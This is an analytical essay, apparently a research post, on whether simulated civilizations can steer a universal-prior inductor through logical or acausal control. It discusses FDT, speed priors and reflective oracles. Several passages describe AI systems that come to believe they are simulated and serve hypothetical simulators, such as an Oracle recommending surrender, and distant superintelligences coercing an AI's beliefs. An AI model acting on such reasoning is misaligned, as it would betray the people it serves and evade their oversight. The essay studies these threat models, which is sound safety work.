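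They count Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* among the theory's forerunners and take the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem from it. Carlsmith borrows another of Drescher's ideas, practising the original problem with play money. Box B is full whenever the player takes only B and empty whenever she takes both, and after many rounds she begins to feel that she is simply deciding what the box contains. The simulators can't practise like this because they never see what their programs print.

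### Supposing something impossible

Although a memory cell can flip, D can't return 0 on s, because 8 is greater than 3. The conditional "if D had returned 0, M(x1) would have been smaller" therefore supposes something that happens in no possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare supposing a different output to supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, and they consider the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions to be FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

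Giving D a coin to toss doesn't help. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), even an agent whose best strategy is to mix its actions at random should choose that mixture by a deterministic procedure. In the universal prior, the results of any coin tosses are part of the program, so each complete program still has only one output.

Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate enough description of the world gives probability zero to every act it won't perform. Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare its actual choice with.

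A commenter called Dweomite raises this problem for the twins in Carlsmith's essay. If both copies take the thousand dollars, then "if you had sent the million, so would your copy" and "if you had sent the million, your copy would still have taken the thousand" are both provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Carlsmith rules out the case where the copies act differently because the set-up makes it impossible. But the set-up also makes one of the two remaining cases impossible, since the program they run does only one thing. Dweomite asks in what sense both remaining cases are still possible.

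The best answer is that these suppositions are possible as far as the agent can tell. Before D compares 8 with 3, it may already know that every program containing it will print whatever it returns, but not know what it will return. It can then rule out the case in which half of them print 1 and half print 0, but not the cases in which they all print 1 or all print 0. Yudkowsky and Soares defend impossible suppositions by noting that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison works well for an agent that is still deliberating, but less well for one that has finished, because a mathematician who has proved a theorem normally stops asking what would follow if it were false.

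It is also unclear how much else should change under the supposition. Given the simulators' estimates, "D returns 1" is true exactly when 8 is greater than 3. If changing D's answer also changes that comparison, every other calculation that relies on it goes wrong, including those that keep the simulators' universe going. If the comparison stays the same, it is still unclear whether the supposition should change the output of a second procedure that someone wrote independently and that always agrees with D. The simulators' weight in the prior includes a great many such near-copies, so the answer affects how much of M they control. Pearl's method gives a definite answer once somebody has drawn the graph. Experiments can check parts of the graph when the causes are physical, but no experiment can make D return 0 while leaving arithmetic unchanged.

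### Why a different agent is no substitute

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a theory in which the agent considers what would happen if she had used a different decision function. She would be supposing something that could have been true, for instance that somebody else was choosing. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem models her actual function, so she would also have to imagine that the predictor's model of her had changed. This brings back the question of what would happen if her actual function behaved differently.

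The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposes a simpler replacement in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares need an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". That is an ordinary contingent claim, since there are possible agents who choose A.

For Newcomb's problem this may be an improvement, but it can't give the simulators any influence over M. Suppose W′ is a program just like W except that its decision procedure returns 0 on s. As a program, W′ already has its own term in the sum. If the simulators suppose that they are the kind of agent who returns 0, they are supposing that they live in W′ rather than W. This changes their supposed location, but not the weights of the programs or the value of M. In a separate post, Schwarz says that the philosopher Cian Dorr makes a strong case that if the present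 of a deterministic world were different, its past would have been too. But a universe with a different starting state is also a different program with its own term. M has the same value in every possible world, so no supposition about a possible world can alter it. Anyone who thinks that the simulators control M, and not just their own program's run, therefore has to make sense of impossible suppositions.

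*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this difficulty is easy to overlook. Whoever sets up a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can replace it with a different agent, so the correct counterfactuals seem easy to identify from the outside. An agent that is part of the world can't view itself this way. It might try to learn what its options lead to by occasionally taking one at random, but this gives wrong answers in some cases, and simulators who never see their output can't learn from it at all. The paper also argues that it isn't enough to say agents simply invent their counterfactuals, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and we still have to explain what it is.

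### The objections of Schwarz and MacAskill

Schwarz also has worries about the impossible suppositions themselves. First, in proofs by contradiction, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both of Newcomb's boxes, one of them would contain a round square. Likewise, if D returned 0, M(x1) would both rise and fall. Second, an agent who makes the supposition is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her beliefs then break the laws of probability, which undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an existing theorem about rational preference covers FDT.

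His third worry is that it's unclear whether we may hold a function's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that its answer to one problem changes. We have fairly good models of supposing that a particular event happened at a particular time, but "FDT returns A for this problem" isn't about any particular time or place. In the example with 400 and 600 programs, the target's confidence in 1 falls to 60% or to zero depending on whether we hold the other answers fixed. Choosing a whole policy settles the question for the inputs that the policy covers, but not for the near-copies of D.

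Schwarz thinks FDT's wide scope leads to absurd advice. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and since he would rather exist miserably than not at all, FDT tells him to have children. One reader replies that the story is inconsistent, because some ancestor at the start of the line must have chosen without any such reason. Schwarz answers that he never meant the dependence to be perfect, and the objection loses its force if the father only probably followed FDT. Just as the man has to consider his father's choice, simulators who follow FDT would have to consider every civilization that uses the same function, even those with no interest in their target.

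The philosopher William MacAskill also criticizes FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where he notes that academic decision theorists don't take the theory very seriously, although many people in the rationalist community do. One of his principles, which Carlsmith quotes, is that someone who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the option with the best outcome. The usual test is a case from Derek Parfit. A driver who can predict people very accurately finds a man stranded in the desert, and drives him to the city only after predicting that he will pay $10,000 on arrival. Once they arrive, the man is safe and the driver can't make him pay. He should keep the money according to MacAskill's principle, but pay according to FDT.

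In correspondence with Carlsmith, Soares denies that his kind of theory gives up a guaranteed payoff. He argues that, insofar as the driver predicts accurately, a passenger who reaches the city and doesn't pay is as impossible as a copy that acts differently from its twin. Someone at the cash machine who imagines not paying should therefore imagine dying in the desert. Carlsmith suggests that a critic might say this is plainly not what would happen. Soares accepts that this would be a fair objection to his position, but says the complaint about guaranteed payoffs isn't. The two sides disagree about what would happen if the passenger didn't pay, and MacAskill's principle can't settle this because it applies only once we know what each option would lead to.

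Soares also argues that the dispute can't depend on predictors making mistakes. Any problem with a fallible predictor splits into a case where it reasons correctly and a case where it doesn't, and all the main theories agree on how to combine the two. Any remaining disagreement must therefore be about the case where the predictor is right. A perfect predictor is an idealization in Newcomb's problem, but the universal prior actually is one, because M includes the simulators' own programs and so can't be wrong about what D returns. Someone who rejects logical control over M therefore has to reject it even for a perfect predictor.

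### Whether "control" is the right word

Carlsmith accepts the word "control" but not "change". Suppose someone copies the AI system on Monday and both copies make their choice on Friday. The result of Monday's state is already settled, and nothing the system does on Friday will change it. Yet if the system cooperates, it will always have been true that Monday's state led to cooperation. Carlsmith compares this with the future of a deterministic world, which nobody can change either, though we still say that people control parts of it. If a settled result rules out control over M, it also seems to rule out people's control over what they eat for lunch.

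Some readers commenting on *Can you control the past* object to the word "control". One calls it incredibly misleading when the events are merely correlated. Another points out that two atoms with the same starting conditions will move in the same way without either one choosing or causing anything. A third answers that these objections mix up two levels of description, and that control belongs to the level of the algorithm. Physics settles a chess program's move in advance, but it would be silly to ask why the program bothers to analyse positions.

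Soares agrees about the level but is stricter about what does the controlling. If he and Carlsmith faced each other in a simple game and reached the same choice by the same arithmetic, he would say that the arithmetic controlled them both and neither controlled the other. He distinguishes a person from that person's decision algorithm, which is much smaller and occurs in many more places. A predictor might easily foresee that someone will take one box, yet be unable to foresee what he will draw on a whiteboard. On this account, D controls what a civilization of simulators and its counterparts in other programs all write, and no civilization controls the others. The less D depends on the details of one civilization's history, the more programs it occurs in. Carlsmith can still imagine feeling that he controls the other player, and expects that he and Soares would soon be arguing only about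 the best way to talk.

D's answer partly explains M's value, which is a stronger relation than correlation. M is defined as a sum over programs according to what they print, and W is constructed to print what D returns. But a mathematical fact can partly explain M's value without controlling it. Suppose a program fits the target's data and then prints the last binary digit of some enormous factorial. That digit also partly explains M's value, but nobody would say that it controls M. D is different because its answer depends on what the answer would bring about. It returns 1 because a prediction of 1 is worth more to the simulators, and a procedure of the same design with the values reversed would return 0. We speak of control in the chess program because it has this same feature, and D has it whether or not anybody runs W.

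On this view, it is less of a problem that D can't return 0. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes Soares as saying that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. We write a program that ranks its options and returns the best one so that it would be contradictory for the program to return anything worse. D can't return 0 on s because the simulators prefer a 1. "Control" is therefore a reasonable word for what D does, although we still lack a good theory of how far the control extends.

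The simulators' logical control extends at least to M, but M has no effect by itself, because no computer can calculate it and the target has to act on an estimate. If the target estimates M by running W or by working out what D returns, the estimate also depends on D. If it uses a rough rule that leaves out the simulators, their decision still determines M, but the target predicts the same bit whatever they decide.

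## The case that the influence is acausal

The target has to act on an estimate of M. Christiano tells Cohen that, since nobody is running all the relevant machines, he is thinking of systems that reason abstractly about the universal prior, perhaps because they want to base a decision on their best guess about what it predicts. Such a system imagines the civilization inside one of the programs without simulating it.

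Unlike a novelist, who can decide what her characters do, someone who imagines what the program W will print can be wrong, because W prints a 1 whatever anyone believes about it. The target tries to work out what the simulators would write, much as a mathematician estimates how many primes lie below some enormous number without listing them. The simulators' deliberation need not take place anywhere in the target's world. If the target then predicts 1, no chain of physical events leads from their decision to the prediction, and in this sense the influence is acausal.

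This also gives the simulators less to fear, because nobody can switch off a civilization that was never running. If its output stops matching the data, its program drops out of the inductor's sum and nothing else happens. Cohen guessed that of every 32 civilizations that tried to influence their output, 31 would be trying to keep their world from being switched off, but Christiano considered that fear a metaphysical mistake.

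He admits, though, that neither he nor Cohen had addressed whether the imagined civilization's action correlates well enough with the target's reasoning to give the civilization a reason to act. He expects this to be the main point of disagreement for many people. If only one civilization in a thousand acts on such correlations, the simulators' weight falls by a factor of 1000. If none do, he says, "the whole argument breaks down".

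Later in the exchange, he mentions three ways the connection might hold. The simulators might commit early enough for the target to reason about their commitment. Their policy might be predictable enough to correlate with the target's beliefs. Or the target might actually simulate them, in a universe with reflective oracles, which answer questions about probabilistic machines that may themselves consult the oracle. The simulators can affect the target's other beliefs only if they can affect what it believes about them.

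There are therefore three grades of contact, which differ in how much of the simulators' program the target runs.

| What the target does | What connects the simulators' decision to the prediction | What would break the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the whole program | The decision happens on the target's hardware, and later steps turn it into an output bit | The run stops too early, or an optimizer replaces the decision with a constant |
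| Simulates the civilization's early history | A commitment happens on the hardware, and the target infers what later generations will write | The commitment comes after the simulation ends, or later generations can abandon it |
| Only reasons about such civilizations | The target's conclusion and the simulators' decision both depend on how agents of that kind decide | The target's reasoning is too coarse to reflect the decision |

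### Running the whole program

A commenter under nostalgebraist's post gives an example of full contact. Suppose our universe is deterministic, a very short program computes it, and it has a centre we can reach by rocket. We send a plaque there saying that the answer to all questions is SpongeBob. Aliens who simulate our universe and check its centre at time step 10^1000 will find the plaque, look up the reference and perhaps watch the cartoon.

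These aliens don't need a theory of what civilizations usually do, and they may not have suspected that anyone lived here. They would see our plaque even if no other civilization in any computable universe had left one.

Another commenter objects that getting one algorithm to output SpongeBob wouldn't make a Solomonoff inductor watch SpongeBob. On this view the inhabitants are "Platonic agents" who can't communicate or achieve anything alone, so they could only coordinate by all reasoning in the same way. The two commenters have different targets in mind. The objection has some force against an inductor that adds up a great many programs, much more against one that never runs any of them, and none against aliens who run our universe and look at one spot.

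### Simulating the early history

A target that can't run a whole program might still run the beginning of it to check whether the civilization commits to the scheme. Christiano adds that the target could also simulate only individuals or algorithms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that W needs 10^40 steps to reach the output bit that matters, and the target can run only 10^25. By step 10^24, the civilization's founders understand their physics and are deciding whether to bind their descendants to the scheme. The target simulates their decision, stops the simulation and estimates how likely the descendants are to carry out the scheme.

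Suppose also that the simulators outweigh the camera program 1000 to 1 if they act. A target that isn't sure whether they will act averages over both cases, so its probability for 1 is roughly its probability that they act. If watching the founders commit raises the target's probability that the simulators will act from 1% to 90%, its probability for 1 rises by about as much.

The founders' deliberation is now a series of physical events in the target's memory. It passes the tests for causation that D passed in a full run of W, because flipping the right memory cell would make the founders refuse and the target predict something else. Founders who care only about causal consequences therefore have an ordinary reason to commit, if they think they may be in such a simulation and care enough about the prediction. Neal made the same kind of exception for a predictor in Newcomb's problem who simulates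 the agent.

Christiano says this is in some sense the most robust version of the argument. It requires less of both sides than the alternatives do, because the target doesn't have to complete an impossible computation and the simulators don't have to accept any reason that a causal decision theorist would reject.

But the causal reason supports only making the commitment, not keeping it. The target stops watching long before the descendants write their bit, so nothing they do takes place on its hardware. Descendants who consider only causal consequences would see no point in using resources on the scheme. They are like the passenger who has already reached the city and would rather not pay the driver, and the target can foresee their refusal as easily as the driver can foresee the passenger's.

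A declaration by the founders is therefore worth little. They would have to build machines that write the string regardless of what later generations want, or raise descendants who value keeping the promise for its own sake. They would also have to do this early. A commitment at step 10^26 would be just as binding, but this target would never detect it.

The founders in the simulation never make the sacrifices the scheme requires, because their history ends when the target stops computing it. If anyone makes them, it is people in a universe that has the same early history but continues, for instance because it exists in its own right. The founders can't tell which of the two universes they are in, so they have to weigh a causal benefit in one against a real sacrifice in the other.

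Christiano's mention of "algorithms" suggests a test that needs even less computation. If D is small enough to run by itself, the target could skip the history and give D a description of the situation. The decision would then happen on the target's hardware, so the target would not need to rely on an earlier promise. The target would still have to know which decision procedure the civilization uses, and it could learn that only from the civilization's history or from a general theory of civilizations.

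### Reasoning about civilizations in general

A target in a universe like ours may have only a general theory of its possible simulators. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano says that a creature who estimated features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning would seem to be vulnerable even in a computable universe. Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. The Holy One wonders why it is itself rather than someone else, and develops "metacosmology", a theory of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. It can't predict any one universe in much detail, but it can estimate statistics across all of them. It finds that many simple universes contain civilizations inclined to simulate its point of view in order to make it believe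 it is in a simulation. It comes to believe this and starts serving the simulators' wishes.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* describes a similar failure in more practical terms. Humanity asks a superintelligent predictor, the Oracle, whether the president would approve of the decision ten years later if humanity went to war with its alien neighbours, and whether he would if it gave in to their demands. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that there could be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It considers which civilizations would create them and estimates that the aliens' values are more common across universes than humanity's. The simulators would therefore probably show a simulated Oracle approval after a surrender and disapproval after a war, so the Oracle predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

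The Oracle's advice depends on what most of the likely simulators would want, and it hasn't identified any particular one. The way civilizations with certain values and resources make decisions explains both the Oracle's conclusion and the simulators' behaviour. If such civilizations generally didn't attempt the scheme, a competent Oracle would work that out and recommend war.

How far this can move a prediction depends on how much the target trusts its theory. One reader of Kosoy's story finds it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any metacosmological argument. Kosoy replies that this is only because nobody knows any metacosmology yet, and asks the reader to imagine that it explained the exact values of certain physical constants as the ones simulators like to use, and that no other theory could explain them.

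### What one civilization can change

The target's conclusion may depend on what civilizations generally do without depending on what any one of them does. In a reply under the post about the malign universal prior, nostalgebraist raises this as an objection to the whole approach. A reasoner who never looks at an output channel may still care what is written there, because it wants to know what it would see if it looked. But if it only asks whether beings generally write to such channels, a civilization gains nothing by announcing that it will, because nobody is looking at that civilization. The other civilizations know this too, so each becomes more confident that no one will do it and has less reason to do it itself.

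Suppose a million civilizations have equal weight and together would outweigh the camera program 1000 to 1. At first none of them acts, and then one decides to. The true odds for 1 rise from zero to 1 in 1000, but the target's estimate doesn't change because it has learned nothing new about civilizations in general.

The target also does not detect a deviation in the other direction. If all million civilizations are writing the string and one quits, that civilization saves its resources and the target still predicts 1. A civilization that considers only the effects of its own conduct would therefore leave the writing to the others. If they all think this way, none of them writes anything, and a competent target concludes as much.

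The problem can arise even when a civilization has a lot of influence. Xu suggests that a single simple universe might have most of the influence over a given version of the prior. If its inhabitants changed their minds, M(x1) would change a lot, but a target that knew only the general trend would keep predicting the same bit. To detect the change, it would have to identify that universe and reason about its inhabitants in detail. So even among targets that run nothing, some are much more responsive to an individual civilization than others.

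The best reply to the objection is that the civilizations may not be deciding separately. If half of the million use the same decision procedure D in the same situation, and the other half never act, then D's answer determines whether the true odds for 1 are zero or 500 to 1. If D returned a different answer, the trend itself would be different, which is the logical control described in the previous section. The objection therefore applies to a civilization that sees its choice as one among a million, but not to a decision procedure that most of the million share.

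The reply works only if the target can follow D's reasoning and doesn't just rely on a rule like "advanced civilizations usually seek influence". Christiano says he is mainly unsure whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to attempt the scheme. He thinks this may depend on what kind of inductor the target uses and how much time it has to reason, because these factors determine whether the target's prediction is connected to the civilization's decisions in the right way.

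### How reasoning can replace simulation

The target reasons about simulators who are reasoning about the target. Critch (2023), in *acausal normalcy*, argues that this kind of mutual reasoning needn't be an endless regress. In the usual story about acausal trade, civilization A simulates civilization B, which is simulating A, and so on, with every simulation containing all the deeper ones. Critch thinks A and B would do better to write arguments about each other instead of simulating each other, because an argument that refers to itself can still be finite.

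His example is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Write □x for "x is provable". According to the lemma, if □(□x → x) → x is a theorem, then so is x. To apply it here, let x be the claim that civilizations of a certain kind carry out the scheme. Suppose it is a known fact about them that they carry it out whenever they can prove that □x implies x. The proof then takes six steps:

1. x → (□x → x), by elementary logic.
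2. □x → □(□x → x), because anything that provably follows from a provable claim is itself provable.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the civilizations' policy.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because step 4 has just been proved.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Anyone who knows the policy can follow these steps without simulating anybody. But the proof takes the policy as given, and the target would have to work out from its general theory which civilizations have adopted it. A lone civilization that adopted the policy unnoticed would be no better off than the volunteer with a raised hand. Critch is interested in widely shared norms, such as asking for consent before crossing someone's boundaries. He argues that a civilization should ask what others would broadly agree on, instead of looking for one partner to bargain with.

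A reader of Critch's essay points out that without simulation, an agent can cooperate only with those it can prove will cooperate if it does. By simulating others, it can create a link with agents whose decisions would otherwise be unrelated to its own. The same reader concedes that an agent can hardly simulate others about whom it can prove nothing. Still, the reader's point helps explain why partial simulation is more robust than reasoning alone. A target that runs one civilization's early history will notice if that civilization is unusual.

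### What writers mean by "acausal"

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth imagines a universe called Adversaria whose inhabitants want to "acausally influence" Predictoria, a universe where somebody uses the universal prior. They run many simulations of Predictoria's important decision makers and interfere right after pivotal decisions. As with Wei Dai's nanobots, the interference never reaches the original Predictoria. People there respond only because they think they may be in a simulation and try to guess what the simulators would punish. Wyeth's scheme requires, among other things, that people in Predictoria be able to reason about Adversaria. They do so without running it, so "acausal" is the right word for the effect on them.

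Yudkowsky described a similar scheme in 2016, in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. A distant superintelligence makes so many copies of a local AI that the AI can't tell it isn't one of them. The most probable explanation of the AI's observations is then that it is in a simulation where the superintelligence decides what is true. Yudkowsky notes that the immediate harm comes from the local AI's model of the superintelligence, not from the superintelligence itself. However, if the superintelligence uses a logical decision theory (a family that includes FDT and UDT), it may regard its choices as correlated with that model. It would then act as though it could control what the AI believes about it.

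The superintelligence would prefer that the AI expect the copies without it having to make them. In the discussion below the Arbital page, Christiano treats it as a failure to learn from mistakes when an AI repeatedly and wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation. A commenter questions whether the belief would be a mistake. An AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence would recognize a bluff, so the superintelligence would actually have to make the copies, which would take very few resources. Making them affects the original AI only because an accurate model of the superintelligence would include them.

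In both scenarios the simulators run the target, but the three grades of contact depend on whether the target runs the simulators. So even running a million copies of the target in a distant universe doesn't make the simulators' influence on the original causal.

Xu, by contrast, writes that the Solomonoff prior "is running all possible Turing machines". He uses the word "acausal" for deals among the simulators, not for what they do to the target. Civilizations in different universes might want to push a prediction in different directions, but could agree to form a collective that pushes it in one direction. Even if one machine ran all of them, they would have to agree without communicating, because each lives in a separate program. Kosoy, whose target only reasons about its attackers, compares the attack itself to acausal bargaining between attackers and target.

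Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because the writers picture different targets. If Predictoria had a computer that ran Adversaria from its beginning to its output, Wyeth would have no reason to call the effect of that output acausal. If Xu's target could only reason about the machines in the prior, the simulators' influence on it would be as acausal as their deals with one another. Christiano's question about correlation would remain even if everyone used "acausal" in the same way, because it concerns whether an imagined civilization has a reason to act.

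In the comments on Wyeth's post, Wyeth and a commenter disagree about whether to call the same case "acausal". The commenter argues that followers of causal decision theory are open to acausal influence. If such an agent concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it will obey, and the simulators will get what they wanted from the original. Wyeth answers that believing one may be in a simulation is different from making an acausal trade, and that a causal decision theorist will only "pay rent" to the universe it thinks it is in. The commenter replies that this is the simplest kind of acausal trade.

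Wyeth and the commenter agree about what the agent does and why, but Wyeth describes it from the agent's side and the commenter from the simulators'. The agent obeys for a causal reason, since obeying would bring about the reward if it were one of the copies. The simulators never act on the original agent, which obeys them only because it has reasoned about them.

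## Whether the simulators can foresee the effect of their choice

The decision procedure D in the program W returns 1 because it assigns a value of 8 to a prediction of 1 and a value of 3 to a prediction of 0. Both values are forecasts about the target's world, and to make them the simulators need to know what the target has observed, what it will do with its next prediction, and how its inductor turns programs into predictions. Nostalgebraist doubts that they could know all this, because beings inside a program can't compute the universal prior or simulate anybody who uses it.

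That leaves two kinds of world the target could live in. If its physics allows computations that no Turing machine can perform, the target might use the real universal prior, but the simulators can't run a model of its world. If its physics is computable, they can run one, but the target must be using some computable substitute for the prior. The simulators' bit certainly affects the universal prior but may not affect the substitute, and nostalgebraist complains that the usual presentations of the argument never address this. On this view, beings in computable universes can't reason about the universal prior well enough to exploit their influence on it, and they can't influence the practical substitutes that they can reason about.

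### Approximations with no known error

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains the uncomputability with an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a program P could calculate, after any string, the probability that the next bit is 1. We can then build a sequence that always goes against P: the next bit is 0 if P gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A program can print this sequence by running P at each step. P never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. But a Solomonoff inductor gives some weight to every sequence that a program can print, and it eventually predicts each of them well. So P isn't a Solomonoff inductor.

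The universal prior is still lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of estimates that never fall and that converge on the right value. At stage k, the program runs the first k programs for k steps each and adds up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The total rises towards M(x). Cole Wyeth (who imagined Adversaria), Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, distinguish this from being estimable, where the user can choose a margin of error and get an answer within it. The universal prior isn't estimable, because at every stage some programs have printed neither x nor anything else, and there is no general way to tell which of them ever will.

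In the two-program example, suppose the 60-bit camera program prints its next bit after 10^30 steps and the simulators' 50-bit program prints its own after 10^50. Someone who stops the calculation between those points will be sure that the next bit is 0, but someone who continues past 10^50 will give 1 a probability of 99.9%. Nothing at step 10^40 indicates that the prediction will reverse. The prediction is a ratio of two rising sums, so it can move in either direction. As Neth notes, it is therefore only limit-computable. The estimates converge in the end, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

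A commenter told nostalgebraist that lower semicomputability gives a fairly clear sense in which someone in a computable world can use the universal prior. nostalgebraist replied that the answer at any finite time could be arbitrarily bad, and the user couldn't know. A target that has to decide by a deadline will therefore be using an approximation of unknown quality.

The simulators also have to know which approximation of the Solomonoff prior the target uses. Neth argues that two computable approximations of the same prior can go on disagreeing forever, because each fails to predict some sequence that the other may predict well. For example, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss still gives the next bit even odds after a long string of zeros, while another computable prior could give zeros a high probability from the start. Simulators who worked out what a generic approximation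 would predict could therefore be badly wrong about a particular target. If the target's world is computable, they could in principle find out which approximation it uses, but they would need a fairly detailed model of that world.

### Priors that favour fast programs

Any method that returns an answer in finite time has to penalize slow programs, if only by giving up on them. According to nostalgebraist, a sensible designer would also give fast programs more weight from the start, so that most of the programs the method never runs have little weight. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a "speed prior" of this kind.

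Suppose a prior divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so that doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of length. In another invented example, the simulators' 50-bit program needs 10^50 steps, which adds a penalty of 166 bits for a total of 216. A rival 150-bit program uses shortcuts to predict the camera's output in 10^9 steps, for a total of 180. The simulators' program outweighs the rival by 2^100 to 1 under the universal prior, but the rival outweighs it by about 2^36 to 1 under the speed-weighted prior. Simulators who understood that their target used such a prior would see that they had almost no influence over it.

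One commenter denies that good induction has to favour speed, and cites the theories of physics, which would take enormous computation to run. In a similar argument under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant says that most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation. Another answers that scientists comparing two theories consider how complex the theories are and ignore the approximations needed to get predictions out of them. If that's right, a target that judges universes as physicists judge theories could take a slow universe seriously without running any of it. The speed objection, though strong against targets that get their predictions by running programs, is much weaker against targets that only reason about which universes are simple.

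Another reply is that the target could avoid uncomputability by using a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt, some of which still contain universes with clever agents. The target can then compute its prior exactly, but the simulators still can't do so by brute force. The limited inductor described earlier, which runs every program of N bits for T steps, performs about 2^N × T steps, while a universe inside one of those programs has only T steps for its entire history. With N = 50, the simulators would need about 10^15 times as much computation as they have.

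### Why a self-simulation lags behind

If the simulators try to watch the target by simulating its world, they face the endless nesting described earlier. The target's inductor runs the simulators' own program, so their simulation contains a copy of them running its own simulation.

By the time the simulation reaches the moment the simulators wanted to control, that moment is in their own distant past, as nostalgebraist points out. Each copy runs more slowly than the one above it, because each simulation also has to include the target's stars and planets and all the inductor's other programs. If advancing the copy by one step takes 1000 steps of the simulators' universe, and the output channel reads the decisive bit at step 10^40, the copy has only reached step 10^37 by then. The simulators will see the copy write that bit at step 10^43, long after their own output is settled. A channel that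 reads later doesn't help, because the copy always takes 1000 times as long to reach the same step.

Even the most favourable numbers would not remove the difficulty. If the target's prediction can't be computed until the simulators have output their bit, the simulators can't wait for that prediction before choosing the bit. At least one side has to work out what the other will do without running it to the end.

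### Forecasting without a full simulation

D can choose without watching its copy decide, because it only needs to know how good things would be if the target predicted 1 and how good they would be if it predicted 0. The simulators could replace the copy with a stand-in that prints the target's past data followed by a 1, see what the target does, and then repeat this with a 0. Similarly, a chess player compares moves without first predicting which one she will make.

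This works best when the target only reasons about the simulators' program. If the target actually runs it for 10^40 steps, the target's world continues while the computer works, and a faithful simulation has to include that whole period. The simulators would have to skip over it by assuming that little of importance happens in the meantime. They would also need a way to summarize the inductor's other programs, which they can't run either.

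Nostalgebraist accepts that inference might produce answers sooner than a slow simulation. Such inference could plausibly help the simulators find the output channel, since a channel that someone has used once will probably be used again. Deciding what to write seems harder, because it requires forecasting the target's world over what may be an extremely long time.

An inductor searches through programs, and the simulators are one item in the search. More generally, nostalgebraist suggests that if the simulators understood the search well enough to steer it, there would be little need for it, because one could just ask them what it would have found. A defender of the argument answers that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so the simulators could understand the inductor by a more efficient method than the inductor itself uses. His example is a government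 that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of them can guess which signals of competence the officials will trust and where the other nine are weak, and can use this to get his way without building a second government and hiring ten clones. Another commenter objects that the other nine can do the same, so an expert can expect to steer the result only if he's better at it than they are. The defender agrees, but thinks this shows only that the contest is an ordinary game, which some players will win.

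Another reply is that a player can predict the others from facts about their situation, without modeling their thoughts. In the commenter's example, several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, and each knows something different about it, such as its height or the areas of its faces. A good geometer who knows what kind of information each person has can work out who will get an exact answer and who can only set limits on it. She doesn't have to imagine anyone's reasoning, provided that they're all good at geometry. The commenter admits that extending the example to civilizations in different universes is speculative.

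The defender also thinks it is reasonable to assume that the simulators approximate the universal prior well, and to treat their approximation as exact. Nostalgebraist objects that this could hide the part that matters. If the simulators could use the universal prior exactly, the reasoning would return to its starting point after one step, because the prior they consulted would be the same one that contained them. With approximations, the prior inside their model is cruder than the one outside, the next one down may be cruder still, and each layer affects the one above it. Small errors can sometimes have large effects. For example, the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing takes up almost no space, but an engineer who leaves it out will get the whole flow wrong.

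Whether the simulators can foresee the effect of their choice depends on how errors pass between the layers. If each layer passes on half its error, a guess about the tenth layer that is off by 0.5 puts the top layer off by only about 0.0005. But if each layer doubles its error, a mistake of 0.001 at the tenth layer grows to about 1 at the top, the largest error a probability can have.

The defender answers that crude models of the deeper layers are often good enough, and gives chess programs as an example. A program's best move depends on the opponent's reply, which depends on the program's next move, and so on. Nobody can compute all of that, but programs play quite well even if they model both sides as moving at random beyond a certain depth. He thinks the simulators' case is probably similar, though he isn't extremely confident. Nobody has done the calculation for anything like a real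 inductor.

### A machine that contradicts its prediction

The layers behave worst when somebody tries to do the opposite of what a prediction says. Consider a machine with two instructions:

1. Ask whether this machine will output 1 with a probability above 1/2.
2. If the answer is yes, output 0. If the answer is no, output 1.

If the answer to "will this machine output 1?" is a definite yes, the machine outputs 0, and if it is a definite no, the machine outputs 1, so either answer is false. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the answer be random. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with a probability above p?" about machines that may consult the same device. It must say yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly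 p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds avoid a contradiction.

Let r be the probability that the oracle says yes to the machine above, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes every time, so r would be 1 and the machine would never output 1. If 1 − r were below 1/2, r would have to be 0 and the machine would always output 1. The only consistent value is r = 1/2, which is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that remains true once the machine has reacted to it.

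If the second instruction instead makes the machine output 1 on a yes and 0 on a no, the oracle is right whether it always says yes or always says no. Answering by tossing a fair coin is also consistent. So this machine has three fixed points, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour any of them.

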